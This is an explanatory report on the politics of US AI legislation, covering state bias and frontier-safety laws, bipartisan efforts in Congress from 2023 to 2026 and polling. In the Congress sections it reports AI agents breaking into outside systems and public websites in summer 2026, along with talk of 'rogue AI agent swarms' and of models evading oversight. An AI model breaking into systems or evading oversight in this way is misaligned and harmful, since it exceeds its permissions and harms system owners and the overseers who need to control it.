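Idaho's 2019 law covers software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that such tools were free of bias. One opponent denied that they discriminated by nationality, and a spokesman for the state's defense lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias test and kept a rule letting the public inspect the tools' documents, with no exception for trade secrets. The heavily Republican legislature passed the revised bill unanimously.

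A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also helped the bill by describing a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions. The testimony shifted the debate from criminal justice to government's use of technology in general. The bail insurance industry helped draft the bill, because software that gets more defendants released without bail threatens its business. Republicans who listen to industry will sometimes support regulation if an established industry wants protection from AI.

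The same year, Illinois required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Both parties supported the bill. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement mechanism. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

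Colorado legislators voted strictly along party lines on a 2021 insurance pricing bill, which supporters presented as a remedy for discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified in favour. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large exemptions, and no academics testified.

A year later Colorado restricted facial recognition, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted yes. The law was quite strict, pausing purchases of the technology by police and public schools. Six academics supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying. Putting schools and police in the same bill also kept it out of the usual arguments about crime. Jacobson and colleagues treat this as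 an example of subsystem shopping.

Votes turned partisan when racial discrimination became the central problem and the bill required private businesses to do more than give notice. Strictness alone did not make votes partisan, as the facial recognition law shows. But Colorado's two bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and who had to obey them, so the cases cannot show which trigger mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only enacted laws, so they missed any bill that party conflict killed. If the triggers can kill bills, a study of enacted laws will understate their effect.

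Agreement on the milder laws may also be shallow. Jacobson and colleagues call it a possible "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a first step towards further regulation, while Republicans may accept it to prevent further regulation.

### Votes across many states

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger set of votes, covering more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022. Two coders sorted the bills into those that protect consumers, for example from discrimination, and other AI bills, which mostly promote economic growth. The researchers then estimated how party and ideology affected the chance of a yes vote, controlling for committee membership and economic conditions.

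Democrats and Republicans clearly differed only on consumer protection bills, where the probability of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican. Most Republicans still voted yes, though partly because bills that reach a final vote usually pass. A sponsor who presents AI as economic development may avoid a partisan fight but cannot count on extra Republican votes.

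Voting on AI also became more partisan. By 2022 the parties were voting as blocs more on AI bills than on the average bill. But there were only 32 roll calls over four years, so one or two contentious bills could have produced much of the change.

The same study found that states were less likely to introduce or adopt AI bills when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators did not want to seem careless about jobs. But in some of their models, legislators who voted on an AI bill were more likely to vote yes when the economy was worse. That fits crowding out, a loss of attention to AI, better than a rise in opposition, because opposition should have reduced the yes votes as well.

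Both economic results are uncertain. The inflation figure is the national rate, which has only one value each year, so the inflation result could reflect anything else that changed that year. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted legislative sessions.

AI bills also fail for reasons unrelated to party. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that richer states had more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. They also found that highly educated states tend to introduce more ambitious and technical bills, which divide the groups with a stake in them.

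### Frontier laws in California and New York

None of the four early cases concerned frontier AI or catastrophic risk, so later laws are a harder test of the framework. The table shows floor votes on three frontier bills and on Colorado's rewrite of its general AI law. Democrats were the lead sponsors of all four. The votes on SB 1047 come from Bustamante in the legal newsletter IRIS, those on SB 53 from the bill tracker LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025), those on the RAISE Act from the bill tracker PRIA (*Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*), and those on Colorado's law from KUNC (*Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026).

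| Bill | Early floor vote | Later floor votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Senate 32–1 | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Senate 37–0 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | — | Senate 58–1 | Signed, then amended |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | — | House 57–6, Senate 34–1 | Signed, replacing a 2024 law |

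Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to disclose how they prevented large-scale harms and when they would shut a model down, and made them liable for catastrophes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). In August 2024 Wiener softened the bill on the industry's advice, but votes against it in the Senate rose from one to nine. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. A weaker policy tool should have attracted votes, so the stakeholder trigger explains the increase in opposition better.

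Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like the bill's sponsor, vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic functions and did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener wrote its findings into SB 53 in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. By then the Senate had passed a narrower version, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The California Legislature's floor analysis (2025) lists all ten Republican senators among the 37 who voted for it.

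The September vote on the full bill was 29 to 8. With only ten Republicans in the chamber, eight noes suggest that most of them had changed sides. In the Assembly, the 59 members whom FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists as voting yes include four Republicans. There were only seven noes, and Republicans held 20 seats, so at least nine did not vote:

20 − 4 − 7 = 9

SB 53 is fairly good evidence that policy tools matter, because the sponsor, the chamber and the year stayed the same while the bill gained new duties for developers. But Congress was fighting over whether to block state AI laws that same summer, which may have hardened party positions by itself. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented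 the safety law as good for business.

New York's RAISE Act had much more Republican support. It required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Two Republican senators, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, cosponsored it. Democrats held 41 Senate seats, so at least 17 of the 58 yes votes came from Republicans. Republican support for a bill with such heavy fines counts against a simple rule that strict bills divide the parties.

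Industry was a bigger obstacle. Technology companies spent millions lobbying against the bill, according to *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate release from the bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025. The next month the Senate passed an amended version, whose duties fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was passed by Senate* (2026). The version passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

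These votes are weak evidence of what Republicans would do in power, because in both states they were a small minority whose votes could not decide the outcome. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), no Republican-led state had enacted a frontier safety law by July 2026. Illinois, which Democrats control, had passed a bill that would add yearly outside audits, and Connecticut had adopted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

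### General AI laws in Colorado, Texas and Utah

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, covering systems that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it. Almost immediately, he, the law's main sponsor and the attorney general, all Democrats, promised to revise it because of the technology industry's concerns. Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed twice in 2025. The legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 to allow more time.

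Polis then convened a group from technology, business, labor and the law, whose framework led to SB 26-189. The bill passed in less than two weeks. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also omits bias audits and a diversity provision that the US Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Companies must still tell people when AI helps make such decisions about them, and give them a chance to appeal. The rules now start in January 2027.

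Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the Colorado Senate, had complained of the old law's "chilling effect" and welcomed the new one (CBS News, *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*). Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, voted for the new law but said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people.

Colorado legislators, like Idaho's seven years earlier, gave up on proving or preventing bias, kept a transparency rule, and passed the bill almost unanimously. The framework explains the final vote better than it explains Colorado's two-year delay. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office throughout, so the deadlock was mostly within their own party and between interest groups.

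Republican-led states also settled for narrower laws. Utah's AI Policy Act required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were using generative AI. The legislature later limited this requirement to conversations that might involve advice or sensitive information, according to Kiowa County Press' *How states are placing guardrails around AI*. In Texas, the Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed duties much like Colorado's for high-risk systems. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as intentional discrimination.

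Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. Frontier safety laws did better, but only in Democratic-run states.

### Republican states and federal preemption

Many Republican state officials opposed the federal campaign against state AI laws, putting their states' powers ahead of their national party's position. In June 2025 Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders, asking them to drop a proposed ten-year block on these laws. The Senate removed it soon afterwards by 99 votes to 1.

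Republican legislatures kept passing AI laws after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Babwah Brennen found that by 1 July 2026, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted at least one AI law that year, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. States had enacted 109 AI laws in total by then, only slightly fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025.

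The number of states with a new AI law fell more, from 39 to 29. Federal pressure may have caused some of the drop, but the states that held back followed no clear party pattern, and ten of them were still in session.

Trump's order probably affected which subjects the states chose. It said that federal preemption should not cover some state laws, including those on child safety and data centers, and state legislators were very active on both. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. This resembles subsystem shopping, with legislators moving to subjects that the president had promised not to preempt. But chatbots and data centers already worried voters, and Babwah Brennen thinks both would have drawn attention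 anyway.

The political scientist David Primo told NPR Illinois (2026) that big technology companies have "scrambled the typical ideological alignments". Although both parties work on the same subjects, only 31 percent of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both, about the same as in 2025, and only 7 percent had primary sponsors from both. Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental supervision.

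Democrats also introduce more AI bills. In the first half of 2025 they introduced 173 and Republicans 84, according to PYMNTS, which cited analysts at Brookings. Counts of AI bills depend heavily on definitions. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 22 measures passed by late June 2025, when Babwah Brennen's count was around 120.

Conservatives outside government also disagree with the White House. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) argues that state AI laws show what Americans agree on. The administration defends preemption partly as protection from "woke" laws in Democratic states, and Hayden gives Colorado's 2024 act and New York's RAISE Act as examples of laws it targets. "Woke" is a poor description of the RAISE Act, which concerns disasters that injure at least 100 people or cost about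 $1 billion, and which many Republicans voted for. But opponents of a bill can also go subsystem shopping, and the label could still divide the parties by moving frontier safety into the argument about discrimination that split legislators in Illinois and Colorado.

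## Congress: bipartisan attempts from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, AI was one of the few subjects on which Republicans and Democrats in Congress worked together easily. They were still writing AI bills together in late 2026, but by then they disagreed about state laws, who should test frontier models, and whether the government should be able to stop their release.

### The Senate forums and the House task force

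The Senate began with nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, where senators learned about AI from executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held the forums with another Democrat and two Republicans. In May 2024 the four published a roadmap that urged Congress to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, and left most of the detail of regulation to the committees.

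In 2024, House party leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, chaired by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. All 24 members signed its 253-page report, which made 85 recommendations. Task force member Don Beyer of Virginia told NOTUS that the work was "a really fun experience".

Members can endorse a recommendation without deciding which agency should enforce it, how large the fines should be or which state laws it should replace. Those decisions came later and were much harder. Eighteen months after the report, its two chairs were on opposite sides of the main House bill on frontier AI.

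Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blames Trump for the change. He told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". He has an obvious partisan reason to say this. Members had also moved from making recommendations to writing legal text, which would have exposed some of their disagreements under any president.

### The NOTUS database

The best attempt to measure the divide is the NOTUS database of June 2026, in which Anusha Mathur labelled members generally critical, generally positive or mixed on AI. Mathur usually labelled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or voiced scepticism about AI, and positive if they had called for deregulation to advance it.

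Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response. The published party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to one fewer than the 256 members on the final list. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were labelled positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats critical, while less than 15 percent of each party took the other party's usual position.

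Converting the percentages into people makes the divide look less complete:

- positive Republicans: just under 0.70 × 118, or about 80
- critical Democrats: just under 0.60 × 134, or about 80
- together: about 160 of the 535 voting members of Congress, or 30 percent

Another 279 members had left too little material to classify. They probably care less about AI than the members on the list, and some may be easier to persuade.

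The corrections also affected the two parties differently. If the dozen Democrats who left the critical group had stayed, the Democratic figure would have been almost 70 percent, about the same as the Republican figure. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable that AI's effects could lead to "a revolution on our hands". Min's office answered Mathur's email with a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and Mathur moved Min to the mixed group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as very positive. The lower Democratic figure therefore partly reflects how Democrats want to appear, which may differ from how they would vote.

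Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective", and no second person checked the labels. The database shows that the parties differed in June 2026, but it does not track change over time. The evidence that they had moved apart since 2023 comes from the memories of members such as Magaziner.

### Two lopsided votes

Congress has passed at least one AI-related law, the Take It Down Act, with almost no opposition. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it in the Senate, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It applies to people who post such images and websites that host them. It does not require frontier developers to test their models, and Congress could pass it without settling what the states may regulate.

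The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against the ten-year block on state AI laws is harder to interpret. House Republicans had proposed the block, and according to NOTUS, criticism was so widespread that Republican senators had little choice but to drop it. Even Cruz, who had championed the idea, voted to remove it. The majority therefore included both senators who wanted strong state laws and senators who still hoped to override those laws on better terms. The vote clearly rejected one proposal but settled little about preemption, which the White House asked Congress for again in its March 2026 framework.

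The White House needed Democratic votes in the Senate to turn its framework into law. According to LawAI, a research organisation, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and wrote that she did so because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

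Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, released their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call, the draft would apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold New York had adopted in its amended RAISE Act. These companies would have to publish how they judge and manage "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased model weights and handle the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

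In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how AI models are developed, though they could still regulate how people and businesses use them. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

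The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Lieu said it would not work because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", and promised a separate Democratic framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). Safety groups liked parts of the draft but not its preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control, but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state.

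The draft also had critics on the other side. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Obernolte and Trahan had combined safety duties with preemption as a compromise, so people who objected to either had a reason to oppose the draft.

On 23 July Obernolte, as sponsor, and Trahan, as one of five original cosponsors, introduced the safety part of the larger package as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its requirements, which include independent audits and incident reports, are stricter for larger developers. Separating the bill did not end the argument over the states, as the sponsors' summary still promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,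 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The other main proposals

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that the bill would "put a little more process around it".

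After an OpenAI agent broke into outside systems in July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill for powerful models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that incident. The bill would require developers to build in a way to shut a model down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

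| Measure | Main backers | What it does or would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Cruz, Klobuchar | Bans publishing intimate images without consent | Law since May 2025 |
| Ten-year block on state AI laws | House Republicans | Stop most state and local AI regulation | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Trump administration | Override state AI laws | Not enacted |
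| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Published safety frameworks, three-year preemption | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, incident reports, national standards | Revised by Trahan without Obernolte |
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Energy Department testing | Not enacted |
| House kill-switch bill | Lieu, Moran | Shutdown mechanism and federal shutdown orders | Not enacted |

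### September 2026

By September, several bills were ready and the warnings had become much stronger. AI agents had broken into public websites and systems over the summer. In the second week of September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) found in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several new cross-party efforts had begun within a week of those statements.

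The Senate seemed closest to acting. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing the bill with Klobuchar. Cruz was also working on it, and his Commerce Committee would have to approve it.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill, arguing that the "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. In the House, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan group in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Trahan also spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, as did Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. Outside Congress,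 ARI asked Senate leaders for binding standards, joined by organisations ranging from the liberal Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

Republican leaders were already resisting. On 13 September, Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and compared it with the Russia investigation and both of his impeachments. In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

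The comparison with impeachment made the post a strong party cue, because it grouped people who feared AI with Trump's political enemies. Some Republicans in Congress still spoke out. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax", though he also wanted regulation to start with the industry. Hawley kept pressing for a vote. John Kennedy of Louisiana went ahead with a kill-switch bill two days after Trump's post. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

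Party leaders' control of the schedule mattered more than how many Republicans agreed with Trump. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". On 29 September, 19 days after the report of momentum, they wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that Cruz and Klobuchar's talks were at a standstill.

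### What the negotiators disagreed about

The senators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation on developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was meeting this duty. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

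Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and posted her concerns on X on 9 September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the dispute as one over how far to go. In a Senate speech the following week, Cantwell asked for strong federal standards and independent testing, and objected to letting the industry "do what it wants". A duty of care leaves each company to work out what is reasonable. That can satisfy people who want flexible rules, but Cantwell and the safety groups wanted the government to set the standard in advance.

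Preemption made that gap harder to close. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" stops them from going further. Safety advocates lose little under a ceiling if the federal rules are strict, but if the rules are vague, it could leave people with less protection than California or New York already gives them. Congress therefore had to settle the strictness of the federal rules and the limits on states together. Every time Republicans won weaker federal rules, Democrats had another reason to refuse limits on state laws.

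Members also disagreed about who should do the testing. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to be responsible instead of the security agencies, "out in the open where the public can see it". Hawley and Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department. Tillis wanted companies to set their own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

Even supporters of the popular kill switch disagreed about who should control it. Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, while Kennedy's bill would leave the switch with the companies. The term appealed both to members who wanted more federal power over AI and to members who wanted very little.

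### Did the events work as focusing events?

The summer's incidents and the employees' warnings brought AI more attention. According to the theory of focusing events, they should have led to a law more easily because draft bills were ready, but less easily because the president had taken a side. Congress passed no law, which fits the predicted effect of the president's position. But one episode cannot show which obstacle was decisive, since the election was also seven weeks away, the harm was less visible than an oil spill, and the senators had not agreed on a text.

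Solender points out that the parties in recent Congresses have cooperated most often in crises. After the attack on the Capitol and during the pandemic, the Congress of 2021 and 2022 passed large bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety with votes from both parties. President Biden supported all three. Supporters of binding AI rules also had a crisis in September 2026, but they did not have the president's support.

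The events may have affected what members proposed more than how fast Congress moved. In March 2026, Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, that would require companies to disclose how they build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026)). By November, the same two Democrats wanted government safety requirements and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. But their outline appeared sixteen days after the midterms, so the prospect of a Democratic majority may also have made them bolder.

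### The bills of November and December

The outline was for the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs and Beyer wrote with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states add stronger rules. Maloy supported it in modest terms, saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. She also valued that it let Utah set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

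The discussion draft that followed went further than any earlier bipartisan bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. In practice, it could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. That is a long delay in a field where incidents over the summer had already made a draft written in June out of date.

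Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December (Targeted News Service). In September, he had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and compared Congress's inaction on AI with its failure to regulate social media. Hashim and colleagues think the act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's existing approach, though the June order made testing voluntary.

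None of the three frontier bills pending in December, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, Republicans had made preemption a condition of their support. Obernolte had not joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking, and the MONITOR Act had no Republican sponsor either. This is consistent with Democrats losing Republican votes by dropping preemption. But the SAFE AI Act was stricter than Trahan's bill and still had a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who welcomed the freedom it left to Utah. Some Republicans evidently care more about their states' powers than about a single national rule, though one sponsor is too few to show how many.

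In September, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had backed the June draft, announced an Innovators Caucus to represent small AI businesses and start work on a federal framework. A caucus cannot approve bills, and small companies may mostly want exemptions from whatever Congress passes. Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. This could matter more than the caucus because it would give AI its own staff and hearings, so AI would compete less with privacy and surveillance for existing committees' time.

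### Competition with China

Members of both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they draw opposite conclusions from that aim. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS that AI was "a China issue" as well as an economic one. Johnson argued in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump claimed in his "hoax" post that President Xi Jinping had just promised not to obstruct AI in China.

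Johnson's argument applies to only a few of the proposals. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could also slow American developers. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mainly concern audits, reports and tests, so a member could vote for either and still oppose any pause.

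Supporters of regulation also invoke this rivalry. Trahan said that the June draft would let the United States "set the global standard on AI", and Obernolte presented it as a way to keep the country in the lead. The draft's rules on securing model weights serve this aim, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Obernolte could also use competition to argue for preemption, by saying that fifty sets of state rules slow companies down.

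Concern about China can also lead to tougher treatment of the industry. In early December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at hearings about chips that had allegedly reached China through another company. Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas. Like Johnson, the members who attacked Nvidia were defending the American lead, but they wanted more control over the company. Such hearings could also crowd out work on AI safety, since these took place in the same week the strongest safety bills appeared.

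The shared premise has produced little agreement on safety. Almost every member is willing to talk about AI because of it, but each can also cite it as a patriotic reason for the policy they already prefer. A bipartisan vote on chip exports would be weak evidence that the parties could also agree on testing AI models.

### Splits inside the parties

Republicans differed mostly in how much they trusted companies and the federal government. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that "the less government is involved in this, the better", while Hawley wanted a federal testing program. Moran backed federal power to order shutdowns, and in December argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation.

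Democrats agreed more on the need for rules but disagreed about what to concede. Trahan accepted preemption in June and Lieu opposed it. Klobuchar was negotiating a Senate bill that Cantwell thought might be too weak. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, though the party's commission had rejected Trahan's draft in June. Some Democrats also fear losing to China or losing the industry's campaign donations.

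Companies added to the disagreement. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Members of Congress who wanted to look serious about safety could now choose among several proposals of very different strength, some backed by industry.

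These splits make more coalitions possible than a strict party divide would, but they also make it harder for leaders to bargain, because neither Thune nor Schumer could promise that enough of his party would support a deal for it to reach 60 votes.

### Deadlock or lack of time?

Members gave both explanations in September, and Barrasso gave both at once. Thune wondered whether his bill with Klobuchar would get any traction "with everything going on right now". Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Leaders have a reason to blame the calendar, because doing so offends nobody. Cruz's admission is better evidence because it reflects badly on negotiations he was helping to lead.

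House leaders also chose to make the recess six weeks long, and before it began they gave floor time to an AI-related problem other than safety. On 16 September the House passed a bill on the energy costs of data centers, according to an Associated Press report that Saxena's outlet carried. The bill was easier to pass than a safety law because it would only make state regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of new power.

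Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent to pass his bill. This procedure can take only minutes, but a single senator can block it by objecting. Lack of floor time could therefore hardly stop the bill, yet Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too.

The approaching election left Congress fewer working days, and it also gave Democrats a reason to wait rather than settle. By October, they looked increasingly likely to win both chambers, so they could expect a stronger negotiating position in January than in November. Some also feared that Republicans would push a weak bill through the lame-duck session.

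| Proposal | Main obstacle | Reason for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year block on state laws | Rejection | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |
| Obernolte–Trahan bills | Deadlock over state laws, then refusal by House leaders | Democrats objected within hours, and Johnson opposed new rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Leaders' unwillingness to hold a vote | It had been pending for a year by September 2026 |
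| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Deadlock | Cruz said there was no agreement |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Lack of time in this Congress | Their texts appeared about a month before it ended |

The judgment on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the least certain, because the lack of a vote is not enough to establish the leaders' reasons. A crowded schedule cannot fully explain a year without a vote, but leaders may not have been paying attention to the bill, at least before the incidents of summer 2026.

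The Cruz–Klobuchar talks are the strongest evidence for deadlock, because the lame-duck session gave the senators the extra weeks Cruz had mentioned without changing the result. A month after the election, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been negotiating was not among them.

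## Surveys: how divided Americans are on AI and how much weight they give it

American voters disagree about AI much less than members of Congress do, but very few voters name it among the country's main problems. Polls can therefore show overwhelming support for AI safety rules among people who would not change their vote over them.

### Agreement on rules, disagreement on speed

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, after a summer of AI security incidents. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI systems, including 74 percent who called it very important. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

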